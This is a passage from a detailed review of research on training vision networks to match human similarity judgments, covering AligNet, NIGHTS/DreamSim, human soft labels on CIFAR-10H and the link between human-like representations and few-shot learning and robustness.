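| Human agreement | 61.92 | 65.92 | 89.21 |

The paper's main text leaves ViT-L out of its ranges for coarse triplets, which are slightly narrower, at 36.09 to 57.38 percent before and 65.70 to 68.56 percent after.

On coarse and class-boundary triplets, every aligned network scored above the figure for human agreement. The two figures are calculated differently, so this doesn't mean the networks are more humanlike than people. Human agreement compares each person with the majority of the other four who saw the same triplet, while a network is compared with the majority of all five. Suppose four people shown the fox, the starfish and the cat picked the starfish, and one picked the cat. Four of the five match the others' majority, so human agreement is 80 percent, but a network that picks the starfish scores 100 percent. A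 network could score 100 percent on the whole test by always giving the majority answer, but the aligned networks missed it on about a third of the coarse triplets. With only five answers per triplet, some of those majorities could have gone the other way by chance.

Performance on the fine triplets improved less, but Muttenthaler and colleagues were surprised that it improved at all, because the THINGS choices contain almost no information about differences within a category. Every aligned student also outperformed the teacher, which scored 58.86 percent on these triplets. The researchers attribute these results to human information about broad groups combining with the teacher's original information about fine detail.

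Levels also includes response times. The median was 2.04 seconds for class-boundary triplets and 3.25 seconds for coarse ones, and people took longer on triplets they disagreed about. The researchers measured each network's uncertainty by the entropy of its three probabilities, which is highest when all three are equal. On coarse triplets, the correlation between this uncertainty and human response times rose from between −0.014 and 0.184 in the original networks to between 0.479 and 0.506 after AligNet.

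Training on language did not produce the same agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that answered the same questions from a written prompt, scored 61.3 percent on both coarse and fine triplets and 89.9 percent on class-boundary triplets. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 55.0 percent on coarse triplets. These models date from 2025, but newer ones also differ from people on other image tasks. In the 82 image experiments in Wu and colleagues' study of commonsense reasoning, R² with average human answers was 0.45 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.47 for GPT-5.2, compared with 0.95 between two halves of the human participants.

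### How the distances change

Before fine-tuning, ViT-B represented lizards close to some plants and fruits, which share their texture, color or background. Afterward, it represented lizards closer to other animals and farther from unrelated things.

Muttenthaler and colleagues measured such changes across many pairs of images. They used relative distances, because doubling every distance would change nothing about the layout, and expressed each change in standard deviations of all the changes. The averages for ViT-B follow the hierarchy:

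| Relationship | Example | Average change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same subordinate category | Two golden retrievers | −1.73 |
| Same basic category | Golden retriever and poodle | −1.51 |
| Same superordinate category | Poodle and owl | −0.75 |
| Different superordinate categories | Owl and truck | +0.40 |

No label in the triplets named a category or its place in a hierarchy, and Lampinen and Greff conclude that the students learned the hierarchy without explicit supervision. However, the training signal did contain the hierarchy's structure, both in the clusters that determined which images appeared together and in the teacher's answers.

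This layout should help when labeled examples are scarce. If the only labeled animal is a lizard, a classifier built on the original network might extend the label to fruit, while one built on the aligned network is more likely to extend it to a fox.

### Learning from one example and under distribution shift

The main few-shot test worked as in the 2023 experiment, but with only one labeled image per class. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset and fell in the other eight. In one of the largest gains, DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate on a dataset of cat and dog breeds. With ten examples per class, the average gain grew with the size of the classifier, from 2.4 points for ViT-S to 6.3 for ViT-B and 8.3 for ViT-L.

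The BREEDS benchmarks are Entity-13 and three similar tests, in which a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers, then have to recognize poodles and German shepherds. All the students improved on all four benchmarks, and the weakest improved most. Even SigLIP-So400m, the network the teacher is based on, improved after fine-tuning on the AligNet triplets.

However, what BREEDS tests is close to what AligNet trains. A randomly initialized network trained only on AligNet triplets did about as well as the pretrained students on the two broadest benchmarks. The triplets also come from all of ImageNet, the source of the BREEDS photographs. The students' fine-tuning images therefore included poodles, and only the classifier on top faced a shift from its training data.

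ImageNet-A, a more distant test, consists of unedited photographs that networks tend to misclassify and people find easier. Accuracy rose for every network, by 5.6 points on average and by up to 9.5. Gains on other variants of ImageNet were smaller, averaging 1.8 points on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images and 1.4 points on sketches, sculptures and other renditions.

The SigLIP networks got slightly worse on both corrupted images and renditions. Fine-tuning SigLIP2, a newer version with a stronger starting point, made little difference or did harm on these ImageNet variants, though it usually still helped with few-shot learning and BREEDS. DINOv1 became slightly worse at matching human judgments about distorted image patches. Muttenthaler and colleagues think AligNet clarifies concepts but doesn't help when corruption or artistic style causes an error.

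### How much of the gain comes from people

A student could improve simply because it learns from a strong teacher. To check this, the researchers repeated the procedure with SigLIP-So400m's original representations, leaving out the transform and therefore all the human choices. They called the resulting dataset UnaligNet.

Aligning the teacher with human choices made the models agree with people much more. ViT-B's score on coarse triplets rose from 36.10 to 56.15 percent with the unaligned teacher and to 67.72 percent with the aligned one. DINOv2's score, initially 57.38 percent, fell to 49.37 percent with the unaligned teacher but rose to 68.56 percent with the aligned one.

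Forty-nine people rated how similar pairs of images were in meaning. The 200 pairs were those within ImageNet categories on which the aligned and unaligned versions of ViT-B disagreed most. The ratings had a correlation of 0.641 with the aligned version's similarities and −0.122 with the unaligned version's. The unaligned version tended to separate pictures of the same thing, such as two red pandas, apparently because of superficial differences like color versus black and white.

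Human judgments contributed much less to learning from one example. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from the teacher network and the distillation method. The aligned teacher gave better results than the unaligned one in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset, a statistically significant but small advantage. Most of the gain in the 32 improvements out of 40 would therefore probably have appeared without human judgments. The researchers think these judgments matter more on BREEDS, where some students outperformed the original SigLIP-So400m on one benchmark, but they call this evidence only suggestive.

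### Robustness methods and computing cost

Muttenthaler and colleagues also compare AligNet with methods for making networks robust. One is adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it. In published results they cite, a ViT-B network with adversarial training scored 8.8 percent on ImageNet-A and 50.7 percent on renditions. ViT-B with AligNet scored 15.2 and 40.2 percent. Neither method is clearly better, so the researchers describe AligNet as comparable to state-of-the-art robustness methods.

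Changing the pretraining method had a larger effect. A ViT-B network pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images scored 37.4 percent on ImageNet-A, while one pretrained with CLIP scored 50 percent. The smaller SigLIP network with AligNet scored lower than the CLIP network on ImageNet-A, at 37 percent, but higher on renditions, at 81.4 percent compared with 77.7 percent.

AligNet raised scores on corrupted images by only 1.8 points on average. The gap between the two groups' reported scores is far larger, at 72.3 percent for ViT-B with AligNet and 34.3 percent for a ViT-B with ordinary training, but most of it probably comes from differences in how the groups trained or scored their networks.

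Muttenthaler and colleagues do not report processor-hours, but the network that started from random weights trained for one million steps with 1,024 triplets each, or about a hundred passes through the ten million triplets. It still performed much worse than a network with ordinary pretraining. It learned ImageNet classes from one example each with about 27 percent accuracy, compared with 56 percent for a SigLIP network of the same size. Fine-tuning doesn't change the size of a student, so the student takes no more computation to run. The researchers have released the aligned models and the triplets.

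### Aligned networks and other networks

AligNet also makes its students more alike. Networks that were trained differently have quite different similarity structures before fine-tuning, but these largely agree afterward. Some of this agreement must come from having the same teacher.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, studied what 162 vision networks have in common. They broke down the similarities between each network's representations of 22,248 photographs into 50 dimensions, such as one with high values for animals, and scored each dimension's universality by how consistently it reappears in the other networks. Human raters found most of the highly universal dimensions meaningful, usually as groups of related objects, but could not interpret 78 percent of the least universal ones. Networks with more universal dimensions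 also matched human odd-one-out choices better.

Mahner and colleagues then compared nine AligNet models with their original versions. Universality rose in eight of the nine, from 0.203 to 0.258 on average. Accuracy on human odd-one-out choices rose from 48.0 to 57.9 percent. The score for predicting activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognizing objects, rose from 0.352 to 0.404.

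The odd-one-out result is weak independent evidence because the choices it tests and the choices the teacher learned from both come from the THINGS project. The monkey recordings are a better test because neither the teacher nor the students learned from brain data. As with one-shot learning, though, part of the improvement could come from copying SigLIP.

### Similarity that depends on context

AligNet gives each image one fixed representation, so the similarity between two images stays the same, even though people's judgments of it change with what else they are looking at. Muttenthaler and colleagues list this among the method's limitations.

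Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, added context to both original and AligNet models. In one of their examples, which shows a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, a model without context picks the dog as the odd one out because the other two are vehicles. With a picture of a deer as context, people pick the canoe because the other two images show animals.

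Their model calculates the similarity of images i and j in context c as

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the representations after a linear transform and rescaling to the same length. The matrix A_c depends on the context image and determines how much each feature counts. Take a simplified case with two features, animal and vehicle, and ignore the rescaling. The dog is (1, 0), the canoe (0, 1) and the cart (1, 1), so the cart is equally similar to both. If the deer makes the animal feature count four times as much and the vehicle feature a quarter as much, the cart's similarity to the dog becomes 4 and its similarity to the canoe 0.25. The softmax then gives the canoe a 96 percent chance of being the odd one out.

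Born and colleagues trained and tested this on the ImageNet judgments by Roads and Love. They treated the central photograph of each trial as the context, and made triplets from the two photographs that the person had picked as most similar to it and one of the other six. These are the percentages of odd-one-out answers that each model got right:

| Network | No further training | Transform without context | Transform with context |
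|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, original | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| ViT-B, AligNet | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |
| DINOv2, original | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2, AligNet | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
| SigLIP, original | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| SigLIP, AligNet | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |

In the first column, AligNet itself improved the networks by 4 to 19 points on human judgments that were not used in its training. Adding context to the transform gave every network another 7 to 10 points. When the networks had both a transform and context, AligNet improved SigLIP by only 0.3 points but still improved ViT-B by 13. The deeper change to the weights again seems to matter mainly for the ImageNet classifier.

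These figures may overstate the practical benefit of context. The "odd" image in each triplet is always one that the person had not chosen as similar to the central photograph, so a model could often succeed by rejecting the image least like it. Nobody answered the odd-one-out question itself, and Born and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion assumes the two chosen images are more similar to each other than to the rest. Each original trial also came from only one person.

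### Copying human flaws

Muttenthaler and colleagues also caution that similarity judgments may vary between individuals and cultures. The participants in Levels were fluent English speakers aged 18 to 50, and the THINGS choices came from workers on one online marketplace. A 60 to 40 split estimated by VICE could mean that everyone was unsure or that two groups held firm but different views, and the students learn the same split either way.

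Closer agreement with people is also not always desirable. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe human judgment as "full of flaws, intrinsic contradictions and discrepancies" and suggest that a technical system may be better off without perfect alignment. For example, given a whale, a shark and a cow, many people might pick the cow as the odd one out because the other two live in the sea. A network meant to tell mammals from fish should not learn that grouping. AligNet has no step that separates such errors from useful knowledge, and the researchers leave the problem to future work.

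## Training on fine-grained image comparisons and on human disagreement about labels

The THINGS choices mostly compare different kinds of object. Some researchers instead trained networks on people's comparisons of closely related images, which improved counting and image retrieval but usually harmed ordinary classification. Others trained networks on the proportion of people who gave each label to an unclear image, such as 70 percent answering "cat" and 30 percent "dog". This mainly made the networks' confidence more accurate.

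### The NIGHTS comparisons

Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) collected NIGHTS, a dataset of fine-grained image comparisons, for *DreamSim*. For each comparison, they used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to make three pictures from the same short prompt, which named a category such as "dog". Workers on Mechanical Turk then picked which of two pictures looked more like the third, a task called a two-alternative forced choice. Because all three pictures show the same kind of thing, the answer depends on features such as pose, viewpoint, color, layout and the number of objects.

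Fu and colleagues wanted nearly automatic judgments that everyone shares. They started with 100,000 triplets, collected votes in ten rounds, and dropped a triplet as soon as anyone disagreed. They kept the 20,019 triplets that had at least six votes, all for the same picture. This filter removes most close calls. If 60 percent of people prefer one picture, six voters will all agree about 5 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent if 95 percent of people prefer it.

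### The loss and the fine-tuning

The distance between two images is one minus the cosine similarity of their representations. Let d_A be the distance from the reference to the picture people chose, and d_B the distance to the other. The loss is

L = max(0, 0.05 − (d_B − d_A)).

Suppose the network starts with d_A = 0.30 and d_B = 0.28, so the picture people chose is farther away than the other one. The loss is the margin plus the difference, 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07, and training pulls the chosen picture closer and pushes the other away. Once the distances reach, say, 0.25 and 0.31, the gap is larger than the margin, so the loss is zero and this triplet no longer changes the network.

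Fu and colleagues fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two narrow matrices, so in their setting a 768-by-768 matrix needs about 25,000 new parameters instead of 590,000. They trained about 0.67 percent as many parameters as each network contains, and LoRA worked better than changing all the weights.

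The final model, DreamSim, combines the representations of three fine-tuned networks (CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO). It agreed with 96.16 percent of the human choices, where guessing would give 50 percent. This score is not comparable with the roughly 60 percent that networks reach on THINGS, because people often disagree about the THINGS triplets, while NIGHTS includes only triplets on which people were unanimous.

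### Where performance rose and where it fell

DreamSim was designed to measure image similarity. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, tested whether DreamSim's fine-tuning also improves networks at other tasks. They compared five networks, and an ensemble of three of them, with versions fine-tuned on NIGHTS. For the two tasks that require a prediction for every pixel, they tested only DINO and DINOv2.

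| Task | Comparisons that improved | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (labeling every pixel) | 16 of 20 | DINO, overlap with the correct regions: 0.342 → 0.391 |
| Depth estimation | 27 of 36 | DINO, error on one dataset: 4.900 → 4.788 |
| Counting objects | 35 of 36 | CLIP, average error: 1.09 → 0.81 objects |
| Finding the same garment in shop photographs | 18 of 18 | Ensemble, first result correct: 13.54% → 23.39% |
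| Classifying ordinary photographs | 7 of 42 | OpenCLIP, largest drop in accuracy: 90.4% → 83.7% |

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes a representation of each patch and of the whole image. For segmentation and depth estimation, Sundaram and colleagues applied the loss to the whole-image representation concatenated with the average of the patch representations. A judgment about two whole images could therefore also change how the network represents their parts.

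DINO improved on 27 of the 28 segmentation and depth measures, but the newer DINOv2 improved on only 16. The researchers note that DINOv2's original training drew on several of the test datasets, so fine-tuning on other images may have moved it away from them.

The improvement in counting surprised Sundaram and colleagues because the NIGHTS judgments are about whole images, while counting depends on picking out individual objects. They suggest that it came from the many NIGHTS triplets in which the number of objects varies. They had estimated each image's count from the most similar images with known counts. When they instead trained a linear classifier to name the exact count on one of the same datasets, fine-tuning lowered accuracy for five of the six models, in one case from 90.9 to 81.7 percent. They consider accuracy a poor measure here because an error of one object counts the same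 as an error of five. Fine-tuning may also have given the number of objects more influence on the distances between images without making exact counts easier to recover.

The researchers also tested few-shot learning with OpenFlamingo, a model that reads both images and text and can classify a new image after seeing a few labeled examples in its prompt. OpenFlamingo was more accurate when a fine-tuned network chose the three examples most similar to the new image than when the original network chose them. This held for all four datasets shown, including medical images and scenes from a game. The researchers found the same with a newer model, IDEFICS2.

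### Why the kind of comparison matters

To check whether any extra training would have helped, Sundaram and colleagues replaced the 13,900 NIGHTS training triplets with the same number from other sources. One was BAPPS, a set of human judgments about small image patches with blur, color changes and other distortions, and another was THINGS. The third used no human judgments. It grouped two ImageNet photographs from one class with one from another class and labeled the first two as more alike.

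Training on NIGHTS gave the largest improvements in counting, garment retrieval, segmentation and depth. On counting and retrieval, BAPPS and the ImageNet triplets made little difference, while THINGS made the networks worse overall. On a subset of the classification datasets, the unmodified network did best except at recognizing an object's pose, where NIGHTS helped most.

Sundaram and colleagues attribute this to the level of detail in the judgments. For example, someone comparing overall appearance might match a photograph of a poodle facing left with one of a similar-looking dog of another breed facing left, rather than with one of a poodle facing right. Learning from that choice could help a network find pictures with a similar layout but would make it worse at naming breeds. The judgments in THINGS are too coarse for some tasks. Learning that a dog is more like an owl than a truck,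 for instance, doesn't help a network count dogs.

The harm from training on THINGS seems to conflict with the 2023 experiment by Muttenthaler and colleagues, in which the same kind of judgment improved few-shot classification. That experiment tested different tasks and relied on a penalty for departing from the original representation. Sundaram and colleagues used no such penalty, so part of the harm may come from the fitting method. Even with NIGHTS, garment retrieval was best after a small amount of fine-tuning and declined after about 1,000 steps, though it stayed above the original network's level.

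How much training on human judgments harms classification may also depend on when that training happens. In *Beginning With You*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the image half of a CLIP model on NIGHTS before training the model as usual on captioned images. They report significant improvements across 29 classification benchmarks that required the model to match images to class names without labeled examples. The later training on captions may restore distinctions that training on NIGHTS alone would blur.

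*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people understood the features that six vision transformers had learned. People were asked to predict where each feature would respond in a new image, or to describe it. Features were easier to understand in networks that matched people's broad categories more closely, but agreement with fine-grained perceptual judgments showed no such relationship. These are correlations across only six networks, so the evidence is weak.

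### Training on split answers

The NIGHTS filter discards images on which people disagree, but a model can also learn from the disagreement. A classifier normally learns from a hard label, which gives one class a probability of 1 and all others 0. A soft label spreads the probability over several classes. If 70 percent of people call a blurry image a cat and 30 percent call it a dog, the soft label is 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog.

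With targets t and network outputs q, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ t log q, summed over the classes. Three possible outputs for the blurry image show how the two labels differ:

| Output | Loss with the hard label "cat" | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 cat, 0.29 dog, 0.01 truck | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 cat, 0.01 dog, 0.29 truck | 0.36 | 1.63 |
| 0.98 cat, 0.01 dog, 0.01 truck | 0.02 | 1.40 |

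With the hard label, the first two outputs have the same loss, although only one of them confuses the cat with something that looks like it. The most confident output has the lowest loss. With the soft label, the output that resembles people's answers has the lowest loss. The gradient for each class's raw score equals the output minus the target, so training on the hard label keeps lowering the output for "dog" toward zero, while training on the soft label stops lowering it at 0.3.

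In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected soft labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. The images are only 32 pixels wide, which makes some of them hard to recognize. Workers clicked one of the ten class names for each image. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 answers, about 51 per image. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) points out that these answers measure how easily people confuse classes, which isn't quite the same as how similar the classes look.

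### Distribution shift and adversarial attacks

Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of convolutional network on 9,000 of these images at a time, with either hard or soft labels. On 50,000 other CIFAR-10 images, soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 percent. The gain was larger under a stronger distribution shift. On ImageNet photographs in which the "horses" included zebras and the "deer" included gazelles, accuracy rose from 49.4 to 51.4 percent.

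Cross-entropy improved much more, from 2.9 to 1.8 on the shifted photographs. The networks trained on soft labels were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. In a further experiment, the researchers took networks already trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 ordinary training images and fine-tuned them on the soft labels, with no loss of accuracy.

They then attacked the fine-tuned networks by changing every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the loss. Fine-tuning on soft labels instead of hard labels raised accuracy under attack for five of the eight networks, lowered it for two and left one unchanged. The largest gain was from 17 to 29 percent. A stronger attack, which repeats the step many times, reduced accuracy to 0 percent with hard labels and 1 percent with soft labels. The loss rose more slowly with soft labels, but they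 were not a practical defense against this attack.

### Human labels and artificial ones

Some methods produce soft labels without human judgments. Label smoothing takes a little probability from the correct class and divides it equally among all the classes. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target for a cat image becomes 0.91 for "cat" and 0.01 for each other class, so "dog" gets the same probability as "truck". Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion.

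Peterson and colleagues compared human labels with mixup. They also averaged the human answers within each class, so that all cat images shared one soft label, and tried drawing a new hard label from the human answers each time an image appeared in training. The table gives the cross-entropy (lower is better) for three of the eight networks, measured against people's answers on held-out images and against the correct labels on a separate set of new images.

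| Fine-tuning labels | VGG: people / new images | ResNet variant (pre-activation): people / new images | DenseNet: people / new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.54 / 0.62 | 0.65 / 0.61 | 0.59 / 0.51 |
| Mixup | 0.47 / 0.56 | 0.40 / 0.45 | 0.36 / 0.43 |
| One soft label per class | 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.47 | 0.39 / 0.42 |
| One soft label per image | 0.34 / 0.49 | 0.35 / 0.49 | 0.32 / 0.40 |
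| Hard, drawn from people's answers | 0.35 / 0.49 | 0.34 / 0.42 | 0.31 / 0.40 |

Separate labels for each image clearly helped the networks predict people's answers. On new images, however, one soft label per class worked nearly as well, and for the ResNet variant, both per-class labels and mixup worked slightly better than per-image labels. Much of the practical benefit may therefore come from general similarities between classes, such as cats and dogs, which take far fewer human answers to establish.

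The study did not include label smoothing. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) criticizes this study and later work for never comparing human soft labels with smoothed labels, which cost nothing to collect, across a range of smoothing strengths. It argues that the case for paying for human soft labels is incomplete without that comparison.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) defends soft labels on different grounds, arguing that disagreement often reflects real differences in how people see things, so the distribution of answers is the correct target and the majority label only approximates it. This argument is strongest when the goal is to predict how people will respond, and weaker when the image has a correct label, as with a blurry photograph of either a cat or a dog.

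### The cost of many labels per image

Peterson and colleagues paid 2,571 workers $1.50 each to label 200 images. This cost about $3,900 in total, or 39 cents for each of the 10,000 images in the dataset. At that rate, collecting 51 answers for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs would cost about $490,000, even if choosing among 1,000 classes took no longer than choosing among ten. Peterson and colleagues suggest collecting extra answers only for images whose labels are uncertain, since about 30 percent of the CIFAR-10 images account for most of the uncertainty.

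Fewer answers per image may also be enough. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, collected about six annotations per image for two sets of digits, one handwritten and one that a network had generated to be ambiguous. Annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten possible digits. Each annotation therefore took more work than a single click, but it recorded the annotator's own doubt.

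The earlier comparison had a flaw, because asking many people can correct wrong labels, and this alone could raise accuracy. To address this, Pavlovic and colleagues also trained networks on the new majority answers as hard labels. On the handwritten digits that people disagreed about, switching from the original labels to the majority labels changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.7 points, and switching from majority labels to soft labels added another 0.9 to 4.9 points. On the generated digits that people agreed about, more of the gain came from correcting the labels (9 to 15 points) than from using soft labels (4 to 7 points).

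Soft labels had a larger effect on how well the networks predicted the spread of human answers. For disputed handwritten digits, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between people's answers and the best network's outputs fell from 1.66 with majority labels to 0.67 with soft labels.

The generated digits came with soft labels from another network, which were a poor substitute for human ones. People's majority answer differed from the network's top label on about a third of the images, and networks trained on the artificial labels were hardly any less confident where people were unsure. AligNet also takes soft targets from a network, but only after fitting that network to human choices. Pavlovic and colleagues used small networks and simple images, and caution that their results may not carry over to natural photographs.

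Two other recent studies used CIFAR-10H. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) varied the number of annotators per image and found that the cross-entropy of networks trained on soft labels ranged only from 0.54 to 0.59. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) tested a correction for overconfidence that needs only the majority answer for each image. It rescaled the outputs of a trained ResNet-50 and a trained vision transformer, using approximate soft labels made from those answers. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 4.29 to 1.57 percent for the ResNet and from 4.48 to 2.37 percent for the transformer. Rescaling can lower a network's confidence, but it can't teach the network that a particular blurry image of a cat resembles a dog.

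## Whether models that judge similarity as people do learn faster and fail less

The experiments so far changed a few networks at a time. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, instead compared 491 existing networks to see whether those with similarity judgments closer to people's learn from fewer examples and perform better on unusual images. The networks whose judgments were closest to people's did best, but those whose judgments were furthest from people's did better than those in the middle.

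### A teacher, a student and reversed answers

Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted this U-shaped relation from information theory. In their model, a teacher sees a new object and describes it to a student only by answering questions such as "Is it more like a horse than a truck?" The student, here a network taught by a person, uses the answers to work out where the object belongs in its own representation.

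The student misinterprets an answer whenever its own representation would give the opposite one. Let ε be the proportion of comparisons on which teacher and student disagree. The answers then behave like bits sent over a noisy line that flips each one with probability ε. The most useful information that one answer can carry, in bits, is

C(ε) = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

A student in perfect agreement with the teacher needs on the order of d log n answers to place a new object among n known ones, where d is the number of dimensions. Disagreement multiplies this by at least 1/C(ε):

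| Comparisons on which they disagree | Useful bits per answer | Answers needed per useful bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 60% | 0.03 | 34 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The numbers are the same above and below 50 percent because a student who knows that 90 percent of the answers are reversed can reverse them all, leaving only 10 percent wrong. At 50 percent, the answers contain no usable information.

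Class labels can be rewritten as comparisons of this kind, so the same argument applies to few-shot learning, where a student that needs fewer answers also needs fewer labeled examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths derive a similar U-shape for distribution shift. They define adversarial examples as the objects that teacher and student disagree about most, and predict that more agreement always helps with these.

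The model treats every comparison as equally likely to be reversed, but real disagreements are more patterned. A network's judgments might always match people's about dogs and trucks but often differ about breeds of dog, and a single value of ε would describe neither situation well.

### Results from 491 networks

Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured how closely networks agreed with people, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments that about 1,200 people had made about six sets of images. They calculated agreement in three ways: the correlation between human and network similarities, the correlation between their rank orders, and the proportion of comparisons on which people and the network gave the same answer. The last two gave nearly identical results. All the networks could classify ImageNet photographs, though some had first trained on larger collections.

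For the few-shot test, the researchers trained simple classifiers on each network's representations, using 1 to 80 labeled CIFAR-100 images per class. The five networks with the highest agreement did far better than the others at every number of examples. Across all 491 networks, the squared distance from average agreement accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in accuracy with one example per class. The relation was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the images that people had judged.

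They also compared accuracy on the hard photographs in ImageNet-A, on renditions such as paintings and toys, and on black-and-white sketches. This table uses the ordinary correlation as the measure of agreement and gives average accuracy for groups of five networks:

| Test | Highest agreement | Closest to average | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.93% | 10.26% | 30.89% |
| Renditions | 61.57% | 39.16% | 51.33% |
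| Sketches | 48.06% | 26.90% | 38.11% |

The differences are smaller when agreement is measured as the proportion of matching comparisons. On ImageNet-A, for example, the three groups then score 44.56, 18.35 and 29.99 percent. Sucholutsky and Griffiths call the ImageNet-A photographs "natural adversarial examples", but nobody altered them to fool a network, so the results don't show that agreement with people protects against deliberate attacks.

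Comparing groups of five networks also exaggerates how well agreement predicts robustness. Across all the networks, after adjusting for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, squared distance from average agreement correlated with accuracy on these three tests at 0.15 to 0.24, which accounts for about 2 to 6 percent of the remaining variation. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on the tests much better, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.86.

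### How a network can disagree with people and still learn quickly

The theory explains good learning at very low agreement by supposing that the network systematically reverses human similarity judgments. Such a network would have to place things near each other because people consider them different, and it isn't clear why ordinary training would produce one. A network unrelated to human similarity judgments would still match people on about half of the comparisons, the level at which the theory predicts the worst learning.

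The statistical test doesn't settle whether reversal occurred. The theory predicts that the low point of the U is where networks agree with people on 50 percent of the comparisons, but the test centered the U on the average agreement of the 491 networks, which may be different.

A simpler explanation is that few-shot learning and similarity judgments depend on different parts of the layout. Suppose a network places all poodles in one tight cluster and owls in another. One labeled example of each is enough to classify the rest, wherever the two clusters lie. If the poodles are closer to trucks than to owls, the network will disagree with people about similarity but still learn "poodle" from one photograph. This may explain the BEiT networks, which first train by predicting hidden parts of images and which all had very low agreement with people but high few-shot accuracy.

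### Why the correlation doesn't identify a cause

Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that distillation and pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet both tended to improve a network's agreement with people and its learning. If a larger training set makes a network match people more closely and also gives it better features, agreement and learning will be correlated even if neither causes the other. Adjusting for ImageNet accuracy removes only part of this problem, because two networks with the same accuracy can have trained on very different data.

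Many of the 491 networks are also closely related, so counting each one as a separate observation makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Nearly all the MobileNets, a family of small networks designed for phones, had low to medium agreement and learned poorly from few examples, while nearly all the NFNets had high agreement and learned fairly well.

Other comparisons, including the 2022 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, also point to training data as a confounder. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) compared networks with people learning from THINGS photographs. How well a network predicted people's behavior depended on its size, its training data and its own performance on the task, among other factors. The study also included networks that other groups had brought closer to human judgments by three methods,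 but only the gLocal transform improved accuracy on the learning tasks.

Experiments that change a network's agreement with human similarity judgments are better evidence about causes, and their results are mixed. Muttenthaler and colleagues ran a control for AligNet without the human choices and found that those choices accounted for only a small part of the few-shot gain. Fine-tuning on the NIGHTS comparisons usually made ordinary classification worse. The clearest case is the 2023 experiment, in which the naive and combined transforms produced almost identical agreement but had opposite effects on few-shot accuracy, so a network's agreement score can't determine how well it learns.

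Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that it may be better not to align a network at all when high agreement is out of reach, because a partial increase could move it into the middle of the U. But the curve compares different networks, so it doesn't show what would happen to a single network as its agreement increased. They are more convincing when they warn that human similarity may be a poor guide in fields such as protein folding and drug design, where people have no useful intuitions to copy.

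### Matching people with eight broad classes

A network can also match human similarity judgments without being trained on them. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks from scratch to sort ImageNet photographs into between 2 and 64 broad classes instead of the usual 1,000.

Mehta and Bonner derived the classes from an existing network's representations of all the photographs. They found the direction along which the representations varied most and split the photographs at the median, then did the same for the next direction, and so on. Three splits give eight classes. When the network was CLIP, the first split roughly separated natural objects from manufactured ones, and the photographs at the two ends of the second direction showed big cats and fruit on branches. A label carries at most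 3 bits of information when there are eight classes, compared with about 10 when there are 1,000.

To compare the networks with people, the researchers calculated distances between THINGS concepts in each network and in a model fitted to the 4.7 million human choices, then took the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. In the study's first version, a small convolutional network scored 0.576 after coarse training on eight classes and 0.392 after training on 1,000. The eight-class version matched people better on 82 percent of the concepts. Coarse training also gave a better match in a ResNet, a ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional design) and a vision transformer.

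The coarsely trained networks scored higher than every ready-made network in the comparison, including CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, which had trained on far more images. Mehta and Bonner did not test whether these differences were statistically significant. The comparison also left out AligNet, DreamSim and other networks trained on human judgments, so it doesn't show that training on coarse labels produces a closer match to people than those methods do.

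Networks trained on coarse labels for only ten photographs per ImageNet category, about 1 percent of the images, matched people better than a 1,000-class network trained on all the images.

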